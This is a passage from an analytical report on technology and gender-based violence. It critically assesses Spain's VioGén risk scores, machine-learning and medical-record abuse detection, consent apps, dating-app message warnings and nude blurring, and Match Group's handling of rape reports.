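The new rules also require police to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, and to record that they have done so. Particularly complex cases now go through a period of supervision before police stop following them. The revision does not add new kinds of data to the formula. Victoria Rosell, a judge and former government delegate on gender violence, told The New York Times (*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025) that VioGén could be more accurate if it drew on health and education records.

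Officers can raise the score if they think it is too low, but nobody can lower it. Spanish officials told The New York Times that police accept the score about 95% of the time. Eticas gives the same figure but takes it from a 2014 source, so the number may be at least that old.

Eticas goes a little too far in concluding from the 95% agreement rate that VioGén is, in practice, an automated system. Officers have already entered everything they know that fits the form, so they should often agree with the result. A high rate of agreement would be harmless if they overruled the score in the right cases, but nobody outside the ministry can check whether they do. Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggests that people should record their own judgement before they see the computer's result. This would be easy to do in VioGén, and it would also show whether the formula does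 better than the officers.

### What the official studies found

*Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019) tested the previous form on 7,147 new complaints, with 320 days of follow-up. Police recorded another attack in 14.3% of cases, more than half of them within three months. The form flagged 79% of the women whose partners attacked again (its sensitivity) and left 35% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

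For every 1,000 women who report, then, about 143 suffer another recorded attack, and the form flags 113 of them. It also flags 557 of the 857 who have no further recorded attack. Of the 670 women it flags, 17% are attacked again, compared with 9% of those it doesn't flag, so the form sorts women by risk, but weakly. The area under the curve (AUC), another common measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who is attacked again has a higher score than one who is not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The form's AUC was 0.62, and version 5.0's was 0.64.

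In López-Ossorio and colleagues' test, the main score's predictions of homicide were not distinguishable from chance (AUC 0.54). The new homicide score reached an AUC of 0.80, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 60%, but the sample makes this apparently large improvement hard to trust.

The researchers studied 159 homicides, and only 27.6% of the victims had previously reported the man to the police. For the rest, trained professionals filled in the form after the woman's death, using information from teams that review such killings. The comparison group was 2,000 women who had all gone to the police, and officers had filled in their forms at the time. Someone reconstructing a murder will look hard for money troubles and suicide threats that an officer taking a report may never hear about.

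The results show signs of this problem. A woman's belief that her partner could kill her was much less common among the women who died, with an odds ratio of 0.131. Recorded physical violence was also less common. Since fear and beatings are unlikely to protect women, these answers probably partly separate women who went to the police from women who didn't, and VioGén is used only on women who did. The homicide score needs a test on women who reported, with forms completed before anyone knew the outcome.

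Two of the researchers worked for the ministry that runs VioGén, and Eticas is right that most of the published evidence comes from people involved in building the system. The researchers were open about the limits of their data, and their jobs aren't evidence that they got anything wrong. But the ministry has refused to give outside auditors access to the algorithm.

### The women killed after a low score

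Eticas therefore had to work from public records. It found 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 who had previously reported abuse in the parts of Spain that use VioGén. Seventy-one of them (56%) had no protection order, and Eticas counts these as cases that VioGén rated as little or no risk. But judges grant protection orders, and Eticas did not have the women's VioGén scores. A judge could have refused an order to a woman with a high score or granted one to a woman with a low score. Eticas acknowledges that its data reflect the whole system, including the courts, but still attributes the results to VioGén.

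The same problem affects its best-known finding, that VioGén gave lower scores to women without children. Of the killed women who had children, 48% had an order, compared with 6 of the 21 without children (29%). Eticas reports a 44% difference, but the gap is about 19 percentage points. A gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. Judges may also grant orders more readily when there are children in the home.

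The audit's interviews are more useful. Eticas used a survivors' network to find and interview 31 women who had been through the system. They are not a representative sample, and Eticas does not treat them as one. About a third had never learned their score. One thought VioGén calculated the distance for a restraining order, and another had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. A formula that depends on complete answers will work badly in these conditions.

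At least 247 women were killed by a current or former partner after an assessment. The ministry would not disclose their risk levels, but The New York Times found the scores of 98 of them in judicial reviews published between 2010 and 2022. Of those 98 women, 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk.

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband broke a wooden shoe rack and beat her with a piece of it. She was tired during the police interview and wanted to go home. Neighbours who had heard her screams said no officer questioned them. VioGén rated her risk as low. She obtained a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored, and seven weeks after the beating he stabbed her to death and killed himself.

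The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. Those cases are weak evidence against the score. Also, about 83% of active cases in 2024 were at the two lowest levels, so most of the women killed would likely have been at those levels even if the formula worked moderately well. If that share had held throughout, the other 17% of cases would account for 44% of the 98 deaths, nearly four times as many deaths per case as at the two lowest levels. This calculation is rough because the levels changed over the years and women move between them, but it suggests that the scores contain some information about homicide.

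A higher score doesn't guarantee safety either. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman in Benalmádena who went to the police in January 2025 because her former partner was threatening her. She died at her home on 9 February. Police check occasionally on women rated medium risk, and an abuser can easily reach them between checks.

### What would have happened with no score?

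The ministry says repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, and López Ossorio told the New York Times there would be more killings without VioGén. He may be right, but a comparison over time can't separate the effect of the questionnaire from other changes that could also lower the rate of repeat attacks. In those years Spain also had new specialist courts and much more public attention to domestic violence, and women may have begun to report earlier and less severe abuse.

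The individual deaths show that a low score can be wrong, but not that an officer without VioGén would have protected the woman. The Escarraman case is a partial exception because the judge cited the score as a reason for refusing the order, so the score itself seems to have done some harm.

Police protection also distorts validation studies, because the more violence it prevents, the less accurate the predictions appear. Suppose VioGén rates a woman's risk as extreme, police guard her for a month and her former husband never gets near her. Her case looks like a false alarm in the data, even though the rating may have led police to prevent an attack.

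A randomised trial that withheld protection from women in serious danger would be indefensible, but researchers could use the fixed cut-offs instead. Police check more often on women who score just above the line for medium risk than on those just below it, though the two groups are otherwise much alike. If the women just above the line suffered fewer attacks, the extra protection would be the likely reason. This comparison would measure the value of the protection rather than of the questions, but it would be better evidence than anything published so far, and the ministry already holds the records.

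### Looking for 50 women among 100,000

Homicide is so rare that it would be hard to predict even with an excellent test. An event's base rate is how common it is in the whole group being tested. In an invented example, 100,000 women have reported abuse, and partners will kill 50 of them in the next year. A test correctly flags 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags only 5% of the other women, which makes it far better than VioGén's test.

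| | Killed within a year | Not killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 4,998 | 5,038 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,952 | 94,962 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

The test flags about 5,040 women, of whom 40, or one in 126, would be killed. There are 5,000 false positives because the test wrongly flags 5% of a very large group.

The flag is still useful. A flagged woman's risk is about 16 times the average, while an unflagged woman's is about one in 9,500. Many of the 5,000 "false" alarms also concern women whose partners will beat them again without killing them, so protecting these women is worthwhile.

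The difficulty is deciding what protection to give the flagged women. Guarding one woman around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least four officers. Guarding all 5,040 would take more than 21,000. No police force will do that, so police must either choose among the women, which the test doesn't help with, or give them all cheaper protection. A weekly call, a safe place to go and a tag on the man are affordable on this scale, but much less certain to stop a determined killer. The 10 women the test misses will get the least protection, and after their deaths a reporter could truthfully write that the computer had classified them as safe.

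Real homicides are even rarer. The Ministerio de Igualdad's *Principales datos Diciembre 2025* (2025) counts 48 women killed by partners or former partners in Spain in 2025, including some who had never gone to the police. The 247 deaths after an assessment average roughly 15 a year.

The base rate also makes one figure in the homicide study misleading. López-Ossorio and colleagues report that 19% of the women their new score flagged were homicide victims, but victims made up about 10% of the women in that test because the researchers had deliberately included so many. If the same score were applied to the 100,000 women in the example, it would flag 42 of the 50 who would be killed and nearly 40,000 others, so about one flagged woman in 950 would be killed.

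According to Eticas, the designers of VioGén considered police resources when they set the cut-offs. Eticas infers that the system gives only as many extreme scores as police have the resources to handle, and that budget cuts directly reduce a woman's chance of protection. But the cut-offs are fixed, so a budget cut this year doesn't change this year's scores. Rationing is unavoidable, but it would be more honest for the ministry to publish how many women each cut-off leaves with little protection and what it would cost to lower it.

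### Would machine learning do better?

A machine-learning model learns from past cases which combinations of facts preceded violence. Eticas describes one proposal for VioGén in which a model would define the average case at each risk level and assign a new case to the level it most resembles. The model appears to have outperformed the existing formula on past data. Spanish officials told the New York Times in 2024 that they were exploring AI, but the 2025 rules do not include it.

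The most informative comparison of police judgment with machine learning comes from Britain, where most police forces have used a questionnaire called DASH. An officer asks the questions and then judges the risk. Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches using records from Greater Manchester in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*. The officers' ratings were less accurate than a simple rule based only on the overall rate of repeat violence. Machine learning applied to the DASH answers did better, and a model using two years of criminal history did better still. Adding the DASH answers to that model barely improved it.

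Police still have reason to ask questions, because a woman's answers can reveal that she plans to leave on Friday or that her abuser has a key to her new flat, and an officer can act on either. After critical media reports, SafeLives' *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* (2025) described the questionnaire as a guide to a conversation and "never a substitute for professional judgement", and the charity called for a government-led overhaul. Grogger and colleagues suggest using criminal histories to decide which calls to answer first, then making a more careful assessment, which seems sensible.

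*Forecasting Domestic Violence* (Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, 2016) describes a model trained on more than 28,000 US court hearings at which judges decided whether to release people accused of domestic violence. About 20% of those released were arrested for another such offence within two years. The researchers estimated that the figure would have been 10% if judges had released only people the model classified as safe. Like the Manchester study, this one only analysed old records. The reduction would also require detaining more people who have not been convicted, some of whom would never have offended again.

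Some products are already in use with less evidence. *Data, not gut instinct*, a profile of the co-founder of a German tool called Lizzy, reports that several counselling centres use it and repeats her claim that it predicts future violence with 80% accuracy. Accuracy alone is very weak evidence that a tool is useful, because in the Spanish study of 7,147 complaints, a program that always answered "no further attack" would have been right 86% of the time while missing every repeat attack.

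### Finding partner violence in medical records

Many abused women who never call the police see a doctor, and different departments may treat several of their injuries before anyone connects them. *Longitudinal Histories as Predictors of Future Diagnoses of Domestic Abuse* (Reis, Kohane and Mandl, 2009) examined the hospital histories of 561,216 adults in Massachusetts for such patterns. Its model had an AUC of 0.88 and identified patients, on average, 10 to 30 months before a doctor recorded a diagnosis of abuse.

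In *Intimate Partner Violence and Injury Prediction from Radiology Reports*, Chen, Alsentzer and colleagues (2021) used models to identify victims from radiologists' reports on scans. They collected 34,642 reports on 1,479 patients, some of whom had joined a hospital's violence prevention programme. The best model identified 64% of these victims and correctly ruled out 95% of the comparison patients. It typically flagged a victim about three years before she joined the programme.

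These results are much better than VioGén's, but the task is easier because violence that is already happening is far more common than homicide, and it leaves fractures. The base rate still affects how many flags are wrong. If 50 of every 1,000 women who had scans were living with a violent partner, the radiology model would flag 32 of them and about 48 other women, so six in ten flags would be wrong. That error rate is tolerable if a flag leads a nurse to ask the woman about abuse in private, but not if it leads to a call to the police.

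Both studies analyzed past records, and neither tested whether flagging patients helped them. Trials of ordinary screening, in which patients answer questions about abuse, give reason for caution. Klevens and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Screening for Partner Violence on Women's Quality of Life*, randomly assigned 2,708 women at Chicago-area clinics to computer screening with a list of local services, the list alone, or neither. A year later, the groups did not differ in quality of life or in how many women had suffered further violence. Finding victims helps only if the clinic can then offer something that works, such as an advocate who stays in contact.

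### Who agreed to be screened?

A woman may have good reasons to lie when a nurse asks her about abuse. A model that looks for signs of abuse in her scans takes that choice away, when she agreed only to an X-ray of her wrist. Hospitals do search records for other dangers, such as drug interactions, without asking each time. But an abuse alert could put her at risk in a way that a drug warning doesn't, because her abuser may be sitting beside her and find out about it.

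A hospital could tell patients about the screening and let them opt out, but a controlling partner might also find out and insist that the patient opt out. A better safeguard is to limit what a flag can do, so that the patient still decides whether to disclose the abuse. The flag could prompt a clinician to see her alone and ask about abuse, and the hospital could delete the flag if she says no. This won't work everywhere, because some American states require clinicians to report certain assault injuries to the police whatever the patient wants.

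Spanish police leave women less choice. They assess a woman's risk whether or not she has made a complaint. If she repeatedly refuses protection, they can close her case only when the risk is low or medium and no court order is in force, and they must first try to find out why she is refusing. The justification is that a violent man may be dictating her answer. That is a strong argument when her life is in danger, but the policy also lets officials override the decisions of a woman whose partner has controlled her for years.

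Secrecy matters as much as consent. Many patients can now read their notes online, and an abuser who knows his wife's password can read them too. If he sees an entry such as "possible partner violence", he will think she has talked, even if she said nothing and software flagged her old fractures. He may punish her or stop her from going back. A hospital should therefore keep flags out of online records, letters, bills and the records of any children whose files he can open. Staff should also keep the flag off any screen he can see. Under the Spanish rules, officers who visit a woman should wear plain clothes and use unmarked cars where possible, because their visits carry a similar danger.

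### Violence that nobody recorded

All these models learn from written records. In a Spanish survey that Eticas cites, only 21.7% of women who had suffered partner violence had reported it. Police had no report of abuse for three-quarters of the women killed since 2007, so these women never had a VioGén score, and a better formula would not have helped them.

The gaps are larger for some women than for others. A woman without legal residence may fear deportation if she goes to the police, and a woman in a village may know the officer. Luz, from southern Spain, told the New York Times that she repeatedly received a low risk score because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell police everything. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her risk level rose to extreme and she received a permanent guard, although her partner was the same man.

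Machine learning may make this worse. If migrant women report fewer repeat attacks because reporting went badly the first time, a model trained on those reports will underestimate their risk. Criminal histories have a similar flaw, since they reflect where police make arrests as well as who is violent. In the radiology study, the known victims were women who had accepted help, and some of the comparison patients may have been abused without telling anyone. If the model flagged one of those patients, the researchers would have counted a correct warning as a mistake.

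Testing a model on more of the same records can't reveal this bias, because those records also leave out the missing violence. Researchers would need to interview a sample of women with low scores, in private and some months later, about what had happened to them. They would also need to include women who never reported anything.

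## Consent apps, dating-app warnings and the limits of technical fixes

Police use risk scores such as VioGén only after somebody has reported violence. The developers of consent apps want to act earlier, by having two people record on a phone that they agree to have sex. Dating companies use AI more modestly, to discourage abusive messages and hide unwanted nude photos.

### Recording a yes

LegalFling, a Dutch app announced in 2018, let users ask a date for consent and send a list of their preferences, such as whether they would have sex without a condom. The date swiped to accept. The app stored the agreement on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Its makers called the agreement "legally binding", but a barrister told VICE that it would not be binding in the UK.

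iConsent appeared in Denmark in early 2021, soon after parliament had made sex without consent a form of rape. As The Irish Times' *Danish ‘sex consent’ app sparks derision and amusement* describes it, the app connects two people through their phone numbers and issues a token that covers one act of intercourse and expires after 24 hours. The app keeps an encrypted copy as possible evidence. Its developers presented it as a practical answer to the new law, but the law doesn't oblige anyone to keep proof of consent. Amnesty International (2020) had a different worry about the law, that its commentary did not make clear enough that passivity is not consent.

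In March 2021 Mick Fuller, the police commissioner of New South Wales, Australia, suggested that people use a consent app. He compared it to signing in at restaurants during the pandemic, which would have seemed absurd two years earlier, but conceded that it might be "the worst idea I have all year", according to The New Daily (2021). The state did not adopt an app, and later that year its parliament instead passed a law requiring a person to say or do something to find out whether the other person consents.

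As of December 2026, no app that uses AI to judge whether someone is consenting appears to have caught on. Cynthia Garrett, of a group that supports students accused of sexual assault, told The Washington Times (2016) that an app would have to follow each step of the encounter and somehow assess intoxication to satisfy American campus rules. Software could perhaps listen for slurred speech or the word "stop", but it would need a microphone or camera running during sex. That would create an intimate recording that somebody could later leak or use for blackmail.

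### Why the record settles so little

People can withdraw consent at any moment, so a tap at ten o'clock is poor evidence of what someone wanted at eleven. iConsent lets users rescind their agreement, and LegalFling's website warned that "no" counts at any time and that being passed out also means "no", according to Complex. But a woman can't reach her phone while a man is holding her down, so the app will still show a yes in some of the cases where withdrawing consent matters most.

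Someone who can force a person to have sex can usually also force her to tap a screen. According to Chatelaine, an app called Wantme? tried to address this with a second password. Each partner typed a password to consent, but a person under pressure could type a different one, which alerted an emergency contact and stored a record of non-consent. This might work if the man doesn't know about the feature, but a man who does can demand to know which password she is typing.

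Intoxication is even harder for consent apps to handle. Good2Go, an earlier American app, asked partners to rate how drunk they were before having sex, but a very drunk person is a poor judge of that. Fortune (2015) reports that the app's creator lost thousands of dollars and faced a public backlash.

Even a perfect record would leave most disputes open. In many rape cases, both people agree that they had sex, and sometimes that part of it was consensual. They disagree about whether the accuser agreed to a particular act, had withdrawn consent, or was conscious. The Washington Times recounts a case at Occidental College in California in which a male student produced text messages where his accuser had agreed to sex. The college still expelled him because it concluded that she had been too drunk to consent.

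A record of consent may also harm the person it is meant to protect. Researchers who have studied apps against sexual violence argued in The Conversation that someone could use a recorded yes to discredit a woman if circumstances later changed. When Fuller made his proposal, a critic quoted by InDaily (2021) asked whether he thought such a record would be a legal defence. If it were, a rapist would have a strong reason to obtain one.

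The best argument for consent apps is that they make two people talk, even if they can't certify consent. iConsent's makers say that consent in the app "can never stand alone" and that people must make sure of it before, during and after sex, according to LADbible (2021). A shy person may find it easier to tick "only with a condom" than to say it aloud, and a partner who has read the list can't easily claim to have misunderstood. The record could also help a victim if she had specified a condom and he removed it, because she would have written evidence that she had refused sex without one.

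This is a much better argument than the one about contracts, and it suggests a different design in which the app stores only limits and refusals. That would keep most of the benefit without giving an abuser a recorded yes to show the police. But nobody appears to have tested whether any consent app improves communication, and couples can exchange the same information by text message.

### "Are You Sure?"

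If Tinder's software flags a message as possibly offensive while someone is writing it, the sender sees the prompt "Are you sure?" and can edit the message, delete it or send it anyway. A companion feature shows the recipient of a suspect message the question "Does this bother you?" A recipient who answers yes can report the sender, as Match Group's then chief executive explained in a statement to US senators (Kim).

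Both features use a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to score messages. Messages above a chosen score trigger the warning. Tinder trained the first version on language that users had reported. In March 2026 it said it was moving both features to large language models, which take account of tone and context, and would also automatically blur suspect messages for the recipient (Mediaweek's *Tinder unveils biggest product overhaul in years at Sparks 2026 keynote* (2026)). The change should help detect messages that are menacing but contain no rude words, such as "I know where you park".

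At the launch, Match said that the warning had reduced offensive language by 10% in early testing, according to Axios' *Tinder tries to curb offensive messages* (2021). In November 2023, Match Group (2023) announced that the warning had "prevented" 500 million potentially harassing messages, and that it now appeared 84% less often on Plenty of Fish, another Match app.

The first of these figures counts messages that users "either edited or deleted" after a warning. An edited message may still be insulting, and some of the originals were presumably harmless remarks that the software had wrongly flagged. Match takes the 84% fall as a sign that users learned to behave better, but they may also have learned which words set off the warning, or moved the conversation to WhatsApp. The company didn't say over what period the fall occurred, or whether the number of users or the sensitivity of the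 software had changed.

The best available check is *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), a randomised trial of a similar warning on Twitter, which Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico ran with the company's involvement. After a warning, users cancelled 9% of the tweets and revised 22%, but users who could receive warnings posted only 6% fewer offensive tweets than those in the control group. That is still a real benefit at almost no cost, and it is close to Match's original 10%. Whether Tinder's effect is any larger can't be inferred from a count of 500 million edited messages.

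The warning is most likely to work on someone who is careless or momentarily angry. A man who intends to frighten a woman can ignore it and send the message anyway, and one who intends to assault her has reason to write politely. Hinge, also owned by Match, has begun sending people who commit minor offences to a course, according to Fullerton (2026) in *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)*. The course could reach some careless users, but it too is less likely to deter those who intend harm.

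### Blurring a nude photo

Bumble's Private Detector, introduced in 2019, checks each photo sent in a chat. If the photo is probably a nude, the app blurs it and warns the recipient, who can view, block or report it (Bumble).

The classifier is a neural network trained on two sets of pictures, one lewd and one harmless. If the harmless pictures were all landscapes, the network might learn to flag any large area of skin, so Bumble deliberately included pictures of arms and legs, as Hypertext (2022) reports. Bumble has said that its scale let it collect an excellent set of both kinds of picture, according to Slashdot's *Bumble Open Sourced Its AI That Detects Unsolicited Nudes*. Some of these presumably came from its users' chats, which raises the question of what those users had agreed to.

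Bumble claimed that its software for blurring nude photos was 98% accurate in the company's own tests (Fortune (2019)). How often a blurred photo is a nude also depends on how common nudes are. Suppose the software is right 98% of the time about both nudes and harmless photos, and one photo in 100 is a nude. Of 100,000 photos, it would blur 980 of the 1,000 nudes and 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so about two in three blurred photos would be harmless. Bumble doesn't publish the proportion of photos that are nudes. It has said that 0.1% of its users send lewd images, which some reports misstated as 0.1% of images, but nobody outside the company can calculate one figure from the other.

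A high error rate hardly matters when Bumble only blurs photos, because the recipient can reveal a wrongly blurred picture of a beach with one tap. The same error rate would be intolerable if Bumble deleted the photos or banned the senders.

Bumble blurs suspected nudes and lets the recipient decide whether to view them, so the software doesn't have to detect whether she consents to seeing them. *Defining Intimacy Consent and Harm in the Digital Age* (2026), a set of slides from the Sexual Violence Research Initiative, includes Bumble's description of this as giving the recipient "agency". The description is fair, but it covers only the recipient's consent. If the photo shows the sender's former girlfriend, the app doesn't check whether she agreed to have it shared. No independent study appears to have measured whether blurring reduces distress or the number of nudes people send.

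### When users report a rape

Warnings and blurring apply to what happens inside the app, but the worst harm happens on dates. The Markup's *Dating App Cover-Up* (2025), an 18-month investigation, examined what Match Group does when someone reports a rape. Match owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid and Plenty of Fish, and controls about half of the world's online dating market.

Its central example is Stephen Matthews, a Denver cardiologist. A woman reported him to Hinge for rape in September 2020. Match's policy was to ban every account linked to a user reported for assault, but Matthews stayed on its apps until police arrested him in 2023. In 2022, Hinge promoted him as a "Standout", a profile its algorithm predicts a user will like. A jury convicted him of 35 counts of drugging or sexually assaulting 11 women, and a judge sentenced him to 158 years to life.

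When one of Match's apps bans someone for sexual assault, a shared system called Sentinel records the person's phone number and email address and blocks any new account that uses them. Sentinel also collects photos, birth dates and internet addresses, but internal documents indicate that Match did not use these to block people on its other apps. The apps didn't require identity documents either, so a banned user needed only a new number and email address to return. Starting in April 2024, the journalists opened Tinder accounts, reported them for assault and waited for the ban. They were repeatedly able to rejoin with the same name, birthday and photos, using tricks from online guides.

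Match answered that it takes every report seriously and removes accounts that break its rules. It didn't dispute that it had recorded the extent of the harm without publishing it. The test shows that a determined banned man could come back and that the obstacles were easy to overcome, but it can't establish how many banned men do come back.

I think the case would support critics of technical fixes more strongly if the tools had failed after a serious effort.

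Match never made it a priority to use its best safety tool widely. OkCupid's safety team already had software that automatically banned any profile linked to a banned phone number or photo. Michael Lawrie, who led that team, wanted Match to give its other apps similar tools and trained investigators, and he calls what it did instead "safety theater". In 2024 Match dismissed the rest of its central safety team and moved the work to contractors.

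Tinder has since introduced Face Check, a compulsory video selfie check that can detect when the same face appears on several accounts. Match Group's *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* claims that Face Check and other measures together cut users' exposure to "bad actors" by more than 60%. That term includes scammers, so the figure doesn't measure protection from rapists. Background checks would not have stopped Matthews, who had no criminal record.

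Six of the women are suing Match in Denver. According to The Markup's *Dating App Rape Survivors File Lawsuit Accusing Hinge, Tinder of “Accommodating Rapists”* (2025), they allege that the company told one of them it had permanently banned Matthews, although he was still active on Hinge. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

Stricter bans would also exclude some innocent people, because a dating company can't investigate a rape as the police can. In November 2026 a man sued Hinge, alleging that it banned him without an explanation, though his complaint isn't specifically about assault (EconoTimes' *Hinge Faces Proposed $1.7 Billion Suit Over Alleged Unexplained Male-User Bans* (2026)). Losing a dating profile is a much smaller penalty than prison, so a company can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court, as long as it explains its bans and hears appeals.

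### The argument against technical fixes

Critics of these tools often make a broader argument, which has four premises:

1. The causes of gender-based violence are social, above all unequal power between men and women.
2. Technical tools act on symptoms and leave those causes alone.
3. The tools shift the work of prevention to potential victims.
4. They draw money and attention away from measures that would do more.

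Technology should not be the main response to gender-based violence. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) calls a similar mistake in computing the "solutionism trap", in which designers fail to consider that the best solution may not involve technology.

The first premise is largely right. Researchers writing in The Conversation argue that Fuller treated sexual violence as a failure to communicate, when many perpetrators understand a refusal and ignore it. *Bridging the gap* (Schnidrig, 2026) also argues that AI amplifies existing gender inequality, but adds that AI's possible uses in prevention need more research.

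The second premise is weaker than it looks, because removing an opportunity can prevent harm even when the motive remains. *The British Gas Suicide Story* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) describes one example. In 1963 domestic gas, which then contained carbon monoxide, accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually switched to gas without it, and by 1975 annual suicides had fallen from 5,714 to 3,693. Most people who could no longer use gas evidently did not turn to another method, although the change did not address their reasons for suicide.

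Suicide differs from violence against someone else, but a trial in schools offers closer evidence. Taylor and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 30 New York middle schools to different versions of the *Shifting Boundaries* programme. In one version, pupils marked on maps where they felt unsafe, staff watched those places more closely, and schools could order one pupil to stay away from another. Six months later, pupils in these schools reported less sexual violence from their peers, whereas classroom lessons alone had no such effect. These schools also put up posters, so supervision may not explain the whole result.

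Díez and colleagues (2017) compared American states over 25 years and found that partner homicide was 9.7% lower in states that required people under domestic-violence restraining orders to give up their guns. States that pass such laws may differ in other ways, but the laws plausibly made it harder for some men who wanted to kill their partners to do so.

These cases support measures that make abuse harder, such as app-store removals, limits on image generators and bans that keep abusive users off dating apps. They give much less support to consent apps, which don't remove any opportunity for abuse. Displacement is also a bigger concern online, where an abuser can easily find another nudify site, than it was when household gas stopped being poisonous.

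Critics often support the third premise with a report for UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. In *Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence in an Era of Generative AI*, Chowdhury (2023) finds that most apps for women's online safety make the victim responsible for protecting herself. The evidence is Eisenhut and colleagues' review of 171 apps, nearly half of which were for emergencies. Chowdhury describes the reviewed apps as tools against online harm, but the review's title refers to violence against women in general, and "nearly half" doesn't by itself establish "most". *Rape: Is There an App for That?* (Bivens and Hasinoff, 2018) provides firmer support. It analysed the features of more than 200 anti-rape apps and found that designers mainly addressed potential victims and seldom tried to influence perpetrators.

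This is a good objection to panic buttons and to any system that makes a woman search for her own fake nudes, but it doesn't apply to every tool. The "Are You Sure?" prompt interrupts the sender, and a ban on rejoining requires nothing from the victim beyond the original report.

The fourth premise has the least evidence. After the Larry Nassar abuse scandal in American gymnastics, an app called SafeSport received 1,800 reports of sexual misconduct within a year, but there was too little money to investigate them properly, according to The Conversation. This is a serious failure because people who report abuse and hear nothing may not report it again. But it doesn't show that the app used money that would otherwise have paid for investigators. Nobody seems to have traced such a diversion, though an app plausibly appeals to a minister or chief executive partly because it is cheaper than staff.

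### Two programmes without an app

The fourth premise also depends on there being better measures, and randomised trials offer some evidence that there are. Senn and colleagues (2015), in *Efficacy of a Sexual Assault Resistance Program for University Women*, assigned 893 first-year students at three Canadian universities to either a 12-hour course or a session with brochures. The course taught women to recognise danger from men they knew, overcome their reluctance to resist, and defend themselves verbally and physically. It also covered what the women wanted from sex.

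| Outcome within a year | Course | Brochures | Women taught per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed rape | 5.2% | 9.8% | 22 |
| Attempted rape | 3.4% | 9.3% | 17 |

The women reported these outcomes themselves and knew which group they were in, but the differences are large. Senn and colleagues' course teaches that only the perpetrator is to blame. It still leaves the work to potential victims, which is what critics dislike about safety apps, and it doesn't reduce the number of men who try to assault women. That burden is a reason to work with men as well, but if a 12-hour course halves a woman's risk of rape, it should still be available to her.

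SASA!, a programme in Kampala, Uganda, tried to change whole communities. Trained local volunteers spent several years leading conversations about power between men and women, with support from health workers, police and local leaders. *Findings from the SASA! Study* (Abramsky et al., 2014) compared four communities that had the programme with four that did not. After about four years, women in the SASA! communities were 52% less likely to report physical violence from a partner in the past year and 46% less likely to think such violence acceptable.

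The 52% figure for violence is uncertain. With only eight communities, the 95% confidence interval ran from an 84% reduction to a 39% increase, so chance could explain the difference. The change in women's attitudes was statistically clear. SASA! is therefore promising evidence that a community can change its norms, but weaker evidence of how much violence this prevents.

Neither trial compared its programme with an app, but both used women's reports to measure the violence itself, whereas dating companies have published counts of edited messages and flagged photos. Match could run a better test than either by introducing a stricter check on banned users in randomly chosen cities, then anonymously surveying women there about assaults by men they had met through its apps.
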